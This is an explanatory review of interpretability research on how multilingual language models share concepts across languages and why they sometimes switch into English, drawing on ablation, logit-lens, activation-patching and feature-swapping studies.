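Ablation tests the spread-out account most directly. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), for example, compares removing weights that matter to three languages with removing weights that matter to only one.

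### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they use brain injuries to work out how the healthy mind is organised. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two well-known patients. After brain surgery, HM could repeat a short list of digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which memories had to pass through short-term memory first. On that theory, HM had lost something else that long-term memory needs. KF showed the opposite pattern after a head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. The theory couldn't explain this, so the case favoured models with a separate route into long-term memory.

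Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, a term the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. The equivalent in a language model would be one kind of damage that changes the output language but not the content, and another that does the reverse.

Damage that changes the language but leaves the content usable is weak evidence by itself, because language may be easier to disturb. In the toy model before tuning, French leads English by 2 points and water leads milk by 3. Damage that shifts either gap by up to 2.5 points can change the language but not the concept, even if it has no special connection to language. Much of the evidence from English-only tuning has this weakness, because the tuning changed the language and left the content usable.

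Opposite effects from two kinds of damage are not always evidence of separate mechanisms. Suppose light damage leaves 60% of answers in the right language and 90% with the right content, while heavy damage leaves 50% and 20%. Light damage hurts language more and heavy damage hurts content more, but a single system could produce both results if language declined early and content collapsed late. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, therefore recommends comparing the two kinds of damage on each ability. To support separate mechanisms, one kind of damage must leave language worse than the other does, but content better.

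*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that this pattern rules out one simple kind of single cause. Suppose one resource, *p*, determines both scores, and neither score falls when *p* rises. If language is worse under damage A than under damage B, *p* must be lower under A. But if content is better under A, *p* must be higher under A, which is a contradiction.

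A more complicated system can produce a double dissociation without having a dedicated part for each ability. Davies gives the example of a system in which two parts both contribute to both tasks, but in different proportions. Partial damage to either part would mainly affect the task that relies on it more. He concludes that double dissociation supports separate parts only as the best available explanation.

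Simulations with small neural networks support the same conclusion. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that damage to a network without separate modules normally produces only one-way dissociations, once researchers exclude very small networks and similar artefacts. But he describes an exception in which overall damage produces a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. The languages in a model's training data also differ greatly in frequency, so a fair test has to account for this.

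A fair test also needs answers in languages other than the default. If damage reduced every language score in the toy model to zero except the English default, English answers would still come out in English, and the damage would seem harmless. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the ideal design. It tests translation both into and out of English, removes parts associated with language or with meaning, and compares the effects with those of removing random parts.

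### Why a successful repair may not locate the fault

In the toy model, adding 2 to French brings French answers back, even though it leaves the actual fault, the higher English default, unchanged. An intervention on a real model can also fix the output without correcting the fault. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* tests whether switching off 100 neurons reduces confusion. Even if it does, the error may start earlier in the model and only pass through those neurons.

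*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how convincing such evidence can look. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer. They chose the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector to these heads made the model more truthful, but adding one to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

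Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as tuning the model without restricting the edit to particular heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Even a single head could be enough, since 5 of 24 randomly selected heads matched the unrestricted tuning, and none of the 5 was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Comparing with random parts is therefore not always enough, because a crude edit may fail where a better one would succeed.

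*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a related result for facts. Tracing which layers a model relied on to recall a fact didn't predict where editing the fact would work best.

Ablation is less open to this objection because it removes something the model already has, whereas an optimised edit can add new behaviour. But removing one part can also disrupt others that depend on it. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects of damage as a stress test of the whole model, not as direct evidence of what the damaged part normally does.

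To find where tuning caused a fault, researchers could put the model's original weights back one part at a time. If the right language came back only when one particular part was restored, that would be much better evidence of where the fault lies than a repair that works by adding something new.

### Why a readable signal may be unused

Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, to look for information inside the model. A probe could probably identify the language at many layers even in a model with no separate control mechanism for output language, because French and Korean text, for example, consist largely of different tokens.

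*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. The method removes this information from the vectors and checks whether the output changes. In the simplest case, if the probe reads a direction *w* of length 1, the method replaces each vector *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

which has no component along *w*. The researchers found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model relied on the information.

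*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap between what a probe detects and what affects a model's answers, using a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in a Gemma 2 model. The researchers used an auxiliary network to break the model's vectors into simpler features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly in both reversed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

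Failing to find a language signal with a simple probe doesn't rule out a control mechanism, because the signal may take a form that the probe can't detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images. At some positions in the middle layers, probes could recover little information about the count, yet patching the vectors there changed the model's answer.

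## Do different languages share the same concepts inside the model?

The best-known experiment on shared concepts began as a narrower test of whether a model trained mostly on English translates a non-English prompt into English, works out the answer in English, and then translates the answer back.

### English words in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. It used a method called the logit lens. A model normally turns only the last layer's vector into token scores. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer's vector to show which tokens score highest at that point.

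The researchers needed prompts with one obvious answer in one identifiable language. In their translation task, the model received four French words with their Chinese translations, then had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" (flower). In their cloze task, it had to fill in the missing word in a description, such as a description of something that grows in gardens and is given as a gift. For the Chinese tests, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read each version's probability directly. They also tested German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English translation.

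In both tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The largest model, with 80 layers, went through three phases when translating into Chinese:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
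| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

A random guess among all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary has 15 bits of uncertainty, and a choice between two equally likely tokens has 1 bit. So by the middle layers, the model's prediction was nearly settled, and the logit lens showed it in English.

The English word also tended to appear first when the model only had to repeat a word, which requires no translation. The effect was weaker in this task, and in Chinese the correct word became more likely alongside the English one.

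### English words or English-like concepts?

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers contain concepts that don't belong to any language but lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, because the model saw so much English in training. They prefer this explanation of the results to the more obvious one, that the model translates into English.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Each vector has two numbers, one for the concept of a flower and one for language, where negative means English and positive means Chinese. The stored vector for the English token "flower" is (0.9, −0.4), and the one for the Chinese token is (0.5, 0.9). A middle-layer vector of (4, 0) contains the concept but no language. Its dot product with the English token is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and with the Chinese token 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, so the logit lens shows "flower". If later layers change the vector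 to (4, 3), the English score falls to 2.4 and the Chinese score rises to 4.7.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the model's vectors point towards its token vectors in general, on a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%. The score stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of what a middle-layer vector contains is therefore invisible to the logit lens. The invisible part could include a concept that isn't an English word, but the measurement doesn't prove that it does, since that part could be specific to English too.

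Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their main decisions in an English-centred space. They had four models write 720 sentences each, in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the model wrote the word itself. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya had the most multilingual training of the four, and Gemma the least.

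Whether a word appeared in English first also depended on its type. Nouns and verbs often did, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles rarely did. A French sentence about a boat on a lake passed through the English words "water", "lake" and "sun", but its "du" and "le" had no English stage. The shared space therefore seems to hold a sentence's content more than its function words.

Schut and colleagues also tried to push the models towards particular topics. They calculated a vector for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and added it while the model wrote in the same language or another. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the concept space is universal.

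This argument isn't conclusive, because a model that has read far more English may produce more accurate vectors from English sentences, and a more accurate vector for a shared concept would also steer the model better. Vectors for the same topic from different languages pointed in fairly similar directions, though part of the difference between them depended on the language.

The two teams' findings differ less than their conclusions. Both found that content words lean towards English in the middle layers and reach the output language late. The logit lens would show English words whether the middle stage is English or only close to it, so it can't distinguish between the two. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a shared space even without English, which favours the view that the middle stage is only close to English. Moving a concept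 between languages and testing whether the model can still use it provides more direct evidence.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They paired prompts that differed in both language and content. For example, the source prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt began with five solved examples. They copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer and position of the target prompt, then let the model complete the target prompt. They repeated this at every layer for 200 prompt pairs.

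| Layer of the patch | Most probable output | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | Language only |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | Language and concept |

At layers 12 to 16, the vector at the end of the prompt evidently contained the output language but not yet the concept. Patching the vector at these layers changed the output language, but the model still took the concept from its own prompt. Dumas and colleagues note that another team found the reverse order when models recalled facts, so the language doesn't always come before the concept.

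No layer in this experiment produced the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese. To get it, the researchers patched the word being translated instead of the end of the prompt, replacing the vector there at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave "book" in Chinese. When they started at a later layer, the patch had no effect, because by then no information moved from that position to the end of the prompt.

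So in these prompts, the language and the concept can each be changed independently. This suggests that they are separable, but it doesn't yet show that languages share the concept. The vector might represent "the German word for book", which the model could then translate into Chinese using a mechanism specific to that pair of languages. With ten languages, such a system would need 90 translation mechanisms, whereas a system with shared concepts would need only ten ways of putting a concept into words, one for each language.

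Dumas and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities by averaging. They took vectors for the same concept from prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and five output languages (Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean), and patched their average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

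average vector = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be an incoherent mixture that the model can't translate.

The average gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than a vector from a single prompt did. Averaging over several prompts in the *same* pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement didn't come only from smoothing out random differences between prompts. The same benefit appeared in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

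They also patched averaged vectors into prompts that asked for a definition. The models' definitions of the patched concept were about as close to dictionary entries as those they wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. The averaged vector must therefore contain a good deal of meaning, not only a pointer to a translation.

Still, the test shows only that vectors from different languages have much in common, and that the shared part is enough for the task. Each language could add its own shade of meaning, which averaging would remove. Dumas and colleagues tested simple concepts and did not include words specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

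#### Why the average worked better

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test on 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, saved at different points in pretraining. They used 398 nouns from human translations and counted an output as correct only if the whole word was right. Earlier tests checked only the first token, which doesn't distinguish "organ" from "organizer".

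For most language pairs, patching in an averaged concept produced the right word about as often as asking the model for the translation directly, or more often, even early in training. The success rate varied with the language and how much of it the model was trained on. For Welsh and Swahili, which weren't in the training data, the model could hardly translate at all.

Körner and colleagues also read the outputs and found that some of the apparent improvement wasn't better translation. The French word "coin" means "corner", but the unpatched model often copied it into English as "coin". It also translated "femme" as "woman" where the answer key had "wife", although both are correct. An averaged vector can stop the copying or select the expected sense, which raises the score without making the model better at translating. This weakens the claim that averaging improves translation, but not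 the case that languages share concepts, because a vector taken from other languages still has to carry the right meaning into a language that didn't contribute to it.

### Swapping parts of a thought in Claude

These tests rely on lists of word translations, which are an unusual kind of text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a more ordinary sentence to study whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run side by side or the languages share a common core. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, an unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese that called for the opposite of "small".

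They used an auxiliary network to break the model's activity into features, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as smallness or an opening quotation mark in French. They then mapped how these features influenced one another. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the text and helped select the word. Of 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified maps, so the three computations overlapped heavily but weren't identical.

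The researchers tested the map by replacing one group of features at a time:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym features for antonym features | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Hot for small | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

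The replacement features for synonyms and for heat came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is better evidence of shared concepts than the overlap in active features, because two languages could activate the same feature but use it differently.

However, the synonym swap required setting the new features to six times their normal strength, and a push that large can make a model do things it wouldn't otherwise do. Reassuringly, the answer flipped at roughly four times normal strength in every language. The method also couldn't trace how the antonym features affected attention, a step that seems to be crucial in getting from "small" to "large".

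A broader test used paragraphs on many subjects with translations into French and Chinese. For each layer, the researchers counted the features active in both versions of a paragraph and divided by the number active in either. Compared with unrelated paragraphs, translations shared many features in the middle layers and few at the beginning and end. The overlap between translations was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts.

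English still had an advantage. The features for largeness often pushed more strongly towards the English word than towards its equivalents in other languages, which relied more on extra features for producing a word in a given language. The English quotation-mark features worked indirectly, by suppressing other features that would have suppressed the English word. The researchers concluded that Claude's concepts are multilingual but its default output is English. This position falls between those of Wendler's and Schut's teams, and it resembles the toy model's English default, in which the bias affects the choice of words rather than the concept.

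### Grammar is shared only in part

"Small" and "large" have close equivalents in most languages, but grammar differs more. French nouns have a gender and Turkish nouns don't, and Chinese verbs don't change form for the past tense. If models share only what is the same across languages, they should share less for grammar than for the meanings of words like these.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for grammatical features in Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, trained for 23 languages. They trained probes on middle-layer vectors to detect categories such as number, gender and tense in each language. They then used an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

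Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same category. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Sharing was about as extensive in Llama as in Aya, so it doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of languages in training.

When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. But they noticed that some features important to the probes had less effect on the model's own writing.

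They therefore changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Turning up one feature was often enough to change a sentence's tense, number or gender, and rarely affected the other categories. But one feature wasn't enough for some categories, the researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each category and language, and the output sometimes degenerated. The same feature therefore has a similar role across languages, but changing it doesn't always produce the intended result.

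*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models perform tasks in English and Chinese. The first task has the same structure in both languages. After "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, largely the same attention heads were active in both languages, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between this task and an unrelated one, both in English, was 0.48.

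The researchers found nearly the same circuit, or set of connected parts, in two separate models, one trained on English and one on Chinese. Similar procedures can therefore develop without sharing between languages, because the task has a natural solution. The evidence of sharing in BLOOM is that both languages used the same attention heads.

In the second task, Qwen2-0.5B had to repeat a verb in a sentence about yesterday. In English this means turning "walk" into "walked", but in Chinese the verb stays the same. The model used the same attention heads to copy the verb in both languages. In English, it also used feed-forward parts in the last few layers and two heads that suppressed the present tense. Removing those feed-forward parts lowered the share of cases where the model preferred the right English tense from 97.44% to 47.44%, about chance. In Chinese, the share of prompts where the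 right verb was the model's top choice fell only from 25.08% to 24.19%.

The model thus seems to use shared components to choose the verb in both languages and separate ones to add the English ending. The separation is only partial, because the two tense heads also favoured Chinese verbs with a particle that marks a completed action, even though the model made little use of those heads for Chinese in this task.

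A model may use the same components differently in different languages. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) gave the "Susan and Mary" task to mGPT, a multilingual model, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They traced which heads took part and which signals (directions in the residual stream) caused each head to attend to one word rather than another. When they grouped prompts by the similarity of these circuits, the prompts divided mainly by the order of the two names, whatever the language, and then by language within each group. The model used the same heads across languages, but often with different signals.

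Circuits differed more between languages with less similar syntax (a correlation of 0.83) and between languages that are less closely related (0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because four languages make only six pairs. Three of those pairs involve English, the only one of the four that isn't a Romance language, so English may account for much of the correlation.

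This finding complicates Zhang and Yu's result. A count of shared heads can overstate how much two languages have in common, because the same head can carry different signals for each language. The finding doesn't contradict the patching experiments, which moved meanings directly, but those experiments used single words and didn't test the signals that organise a whole sentence.

### Learning a second language changes the first

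Shared concepts need not be neutral between languages. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents concepts in English. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All 40 models had the same architecture, vocabulary and training method.

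Two separately trained models can arrange the same information along different axes, so their vectors aren't directly comparable. The researchers used 3,000 common English words to find the rotation that best lined up each pair of models. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, in both models, and averaged the differences for each contrast. A wedding dress, for example, might lie closer to red in a model that had also learned Chinese.

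Training two models from different random starting points also produces differences, even if both learn only English. The researchers subtracted this ordinary variation. If a bilingual and an English-only model differed by 0.9 on average, say, and two English-only models by 0.7, the extra difference would be 0.2. The median results were as follows:

| What the paired models had in common | English documents | Extra difference |
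|---|---|---|
| Amount of English training | Same | 0.16 |
| Amount of English training | Different | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | Same | 0.53 |
| Total amount of training | Different | 0.32 |

The first two rows are the fairer test, because in the other two the English-only model was trained on twice as much English as its bilingual partner, which may account for part of the larger gap. The effect was close to zero in the vectors the models store for their input tokens and, on average, largest in the middle layers. It was already present at the first saved checkpoint, after 500 training steps.

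The English concept of a wedding dress depends on which other language the model knows. Shared concepts could produce this result, though it first looks like evidence against them. If English and Chinese use one representation of a wedding dress, Chinese text can alter it, and the change will appear in English too. Chinese text couldn't change the English concept this way if the two languages had fully separate sets of concepts. The languages may instead compete for the same limited set of parameters, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It does count against the idea of a fixed set of universal concepts that every language merely labels.

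The researchers trained only one bilingual model for each condition, so the results for individual languages are uncertain. They also wrote the 50 contrasts themselves. The models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has checked whether the shifts change the text the models generate.

### How far the sharing goes

The evidence for shared concepts is strongest for common nouns and simple relations such as "opposite of". Researchers have moved representations of these between languages in several models, and the models could still use them. Grammatical categories such as number and tense also have widely shared features, but the mechanisms that produce word endings can be specific to one language, and there is little evidence that function words pass through the English-leaning space. There is hardly any direct evidence about ideas tied to a culture or arguments that run over several paragraphs.

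English seems to have a privileged position, but the patching results are hard to explain if the model represents concepts simply as English words. An average of vectors from five input languages, none of them English, worked better than a vector from one prompt. Both this result and the logit lens results are consistent with a shared space that is biased towards English.

In the same experiments, Dumas's team and Anthropic's researchers each changed the output language without changing the meaning, which bears on whether the two are separable. The answers were one word long, the prompts made the desired language clear, and the model normally used it. None of these studies compared a model before and after English-only tuning, so they can't show whether tuning that causes language confusion leaves the shared concepts intact.

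## What happens inside the model when it switches language?

A language switch begins at the confusion point, the position of the first token in an unintended language. Researchers have studied the probabilities from which the model picks that token and the layers that produce those probabilities.

### Uncertainty at the confusion point

Marchisio and colleagues had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts at temperature 0.7 and looked at 100 tokens per answer. Five answers contained English, and 9 of the 1,500 token positions were confusion points. At one of them, the model wrote the English word "called" in a Chinese sentence, although it was the third most probable candidate, with a probability of 22.1%.

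The researchers calculated the entropy at each position. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. It averaged 1.228 at the confusion points and 0.356 elsewhere. The model also drew from more tokens at the confusion points, 3.56 on average compared with 1.61 elsewhere. Away from those points, the five answers containing English had an average entropy of 0.337, slightly below the 0.365 of the clean answers, so they weren't more uncertain in general.

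This fits the idea that chance sampling causes the errors, since an English token is more likely to be drawn when probability is spread over many tokens. But the uncertainty could also result from poor language selection. If the model's internal state represents the concept of water but doesn't specify a language, "eau" and "water" both remain candidates, and the entropy is higher than it would be with "eau" alone. The measurement can't distinguish uncertainty about content from uncertainty about language.

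Nine errors in 1,500 positions is a rate of 0.6% per token. If each token were an independent risk, the share of 100-token answers with at least one error would be

1 − 0.994^100 ≈ 45%

or about 7 of the 15. The actual number was 5, so the errors were a little more clustered than independent draws would be, but with so few answers the difference could easily be luck. The sample may not be typical either. On the full benchmark at the same temperature, only about 10% of Command R's Chinese responses failed the word-level check. Part of that gap could come from the method, since the researchers inspected the 15 answers themselves, while the benchmark's dictionary leaves out capitalised words.

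The effect of temperature is better evidence for chance, though it varied by language. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the share of Command R's responses without stray English words fell from 96.9% to 74.5% in Japanese and from 95.9% to 74.7% in Chinese, but only from 97.6% to 95.9% in Arabic.

### When the wrong language ranks first

Chance explains much less in Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong-language token was already the model's most likely next token at more than half of the confusion points. Always choosing the most likely token therefore reduced the share of translations with unwanted Chinese or Japanese characters only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.2%.

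Their definition of a confusion point is also wider than Marchisio's, because it includes positions where a token in another language was among the candidates, whether or not the model sampled it. The top candidate is the most likely to be sampled, so it probably accounts for an even larger share of the errors in the output.

A token in the right language was nearly always among the top three. The researchers checked only the token's language, not whether it was a suitable word, so this result doesn't rule out weak competence as the cause. A model that can't produce the Thai for "thimble" may still have some Thai token in second place.

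#### Long output vectors

To remove the advantage that long output vectors give to some tokens, Zhang and colleagues divided each logit by the length of the token's vector:

adjusted logit = length of final vector × cosine similarity

At one confusion point they show, the wrong-language tokens that had ranked highly then dropped out of the top ten.

Vector length doesn't seem to be the main cause of stray Chinese, because in Zhang and colleagues' own figures, models with more long Chinese vectors don't consistently write more of it. In Qwen3-30B, 6.52% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, and 1.0% of its translations contained stray characters from those scripts. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 4.38% of those tokens are in the longest group, yet 3.0% of its translations contained stray characters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has no Chinese or Japanese tokens in that group, but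 0.38% of its answers to programming problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew still contained such characters. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that long vectors add to the problem without being necessary for it.

### A gate that blocks the wrong script

Zhang and colleagues used these findings to build the Language Confusion Gate, a small network that runs alongside a language model. At each step, it reads the model's final vector and predicts which of four groups of tokens would be acceptable next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or everything else. Before the model picks a token, the gate removes any Chinese, Japanese or Latin-script candidates from groups it predicts are unacceptable.

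The gate learns from the model's own predictions. For about 78,000 training texts in more than 200 languages, the researchers listed the model's leading candidates at each position, after correcting for vector length. They labelled a group acceptable if any candidate belonged to it. The language model's weights stayed fixed. Among other safeguards, the gate never blocks the script of the previous token, ignoring symbols, or tokens in the "everything else" group, which includes Arabic, Thai and Korean.

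They tested the gate on the translation task they had given the commercial chat models, where any Latin letter is probably an error. They also trained a version without the correction for vector length. The table shows the share of translations that contain characters from an unwanted script.

| Model | Unwanted script | No gate | Gate without length correction | Gate with length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
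| Qwen3-8B | Chinese or Japanese | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Latin | 12.1% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese or Japanese | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Latin | 8.4% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Chinese or Japanese | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Latin | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The uncorrected gate does surprisingly well even though it learned to copy the predictions of the model it corrects. This is probably because most of the training labels are right, and a small network learns the general pattern without reproducing the rare errors. The additional gain from the length correction is the best evidence that vector length matters. In Llama, that gain accounts for more than half of the improvement.

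These error rates alone don't show that the gate works well, because a rule against all Latin, Chinese and Japanese characters would have scored 0% on this test. A harder test is whether the gate allows English words that belong in the text. It allowed English in 86.7% of the places where human annotators judged that Qwen3-8B had used it naturally, and it removed more than 80% of the translations with unsuitable English. But it was still too strict on sentences whose reference translations contain some Latin letters. Qwen3-8B used Latin letters in 46.34% of its translations of these sentences without the gate and 25.90% with it, while the rate for the professional reference answers across that set was 38.36%.

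The model's final vector must therefore contain much information about which script is suitable, even when the model is about to use another one. For stray words, this counts against the proposal that training has erased the language signal. But the signal may come from the text already written, since twenty words of Thai are plenty of evidence that the next word should be Thai, whatever has happened to the model's representation of the question. The researchers also trained the gate themselves, so its success doesn't show that the model has a similar part of its own.

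### How much depends on one token

After a stray word in the wrong language, a model may return to the right language or continue in the wrong one for the rest of the answer. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* tests how much of the later failure depends on the first wrong token. The researchers used the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English, and a copy that another developer had tuned on multilingual instructions. Whenever the original model switched language, they replaced the first wrong token with the one the multilingual copy had produced for the same prompt.

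This raised the average line-level pass rate (LPR) from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the multilingual copy. In other words, changing one token repaired about half of the failing answers. The benefit varied by language:

| Language | Original model | One token replaced | Multilingual copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 34.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% |
| Russian | 28.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% |
| Vietnamese | 11.0% | 62.0% | 97.9% |
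| Korean | 23.0% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| Turkish | 33.0% | 50.0% | 95.8% |
| Hindi | 8.0% | 37.0% | 97.0% |

The repaired answers show that Llama 3 can often continue in the right language once it has started in it. Weak competence is therefore an unlikely explanation for the original errors in these answers, though the score doesn't depend on the quality of the text. The repaired answers also support the earlier suggestion that a small bias at the start of an answer can put the whole answer into English.

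The other half are harder to explain this way because they still contained English lines after the replacement. If the original error had been an unlucky draw, one correction should usually have been enough. Something continued to favour English at later positions, more strongly in Hindi and Turkish than in Italian. Some failures may have occurred simply because the replacement token came from another model's answer and didn't fit the text before it. The researchers note that their method doesn't give the best result that replacement could achieve.

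Choo and colleagues also focus on this position. Their training method, TLPO, adjusts the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the confusion point and doesn't train on clean responses. They suggest that suppressing some tokens of a language also weakens its other tokens, because they all depend on components specific to that language. That explanation would fit a separate control mechanism. But tokens of one language may also have similar output vectors, so a change that lowers the score of one would lower the others too.

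### English stays ahead in the last layers

Nie, Schmid and Schütze, who ran the replacement experiment, used the tuned lens to find out where the two languages diverge. The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens with a correction learned separately for each layer. For Llama 3's responses to prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish, they listed the ten highest-scoring tokens at every layer, then added up the probabilities of the English tokens and, separately, of the tokens in the prompt's language. For failing responses, they did this just before the confusion point.

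English tokens led in the early and middle layers, whether or not the response was in the right language. When it was, tokens in the user's language rose steeply and overtook English in the last few layers. When it wasn't, they didn't catch up, and English sometimes gained further. Nie and colleagues conclude that confusion comes mainly from a failed transition in those last layers, and they test this by removing 100 neurons.

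The researchers selected the failing cases because the next token was in the wrong language, usually English, so English's strong showing at the end is unsurprising. The more informative result is that successes and failures looked similar until late in the model, with no sign of the failure visible through the lens in the middle layers.

That still doesn't show that the fault is in the last layers. In the patching experiments by Dumas's team, the vector at the end of the prompt already determined the output language at layers 12 to 16 of a 32-layer model, before it contained the word to be translated. So a signal for the output language can exist long before words in that language reach the top of the list. If English tuning weakened such a signal in the middle layers, late layers that work properly would still produce the failure seen with the lens. Copying a middle-layer vector from a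 successful run into a failing one would help to distinguish a fault in the middle layers from one in the last layers. The lens can't do this because it only reads the vectors and doesn't change them.

The language labels are another weak point. The researchers used fastText to identify the language of single tokens, although the benchmark treats it as unreliable on lines of four words or fewer. This matters little for Arabic and Chinese, which can be identified by their script, but a fragment of a Portuguese word can easily be mistaken for English.

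### Meaning against language

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives an explanation close to the separate-control account. It describes two interacting processes, one that maintains the intended language and another that represents the meaning of the response across languages. Switches tend to occur when the process for meaning becomes too influential and weakens control of the language. The researchers identified small groups of neurons that help the model keep track of the language. Fine-tuning only a very small set of language-related neurons reduced the switching.

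The earlier toy model can be extended to show how larger meaning scores could cause a change of language. Suppose "eau" gets 4 points for meaning and 3 for language, while "water" gets 5 and 1, because the model's shared concepts lean towards English. "Eau" leads by 7 to 6. If the meaning scores are then multiplied by 2.5, "eau" has 10 + 3 = 13 points and "water" has 12.5 + 1 = 13.5, so the model switches to English even though the language scores haven't changed.

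The original toy model gave both words the same score for meaning, so raising that score could not have changed the language. If this explanation is right, the two processes are therefore only partly independent. Either the meaning favours English, or the process for meaning interferes directly with the one for language. The explanation also makes confusion weaker evidence of poor training, because an unusually strong competing signal can outweigh a language signal of normal strength.

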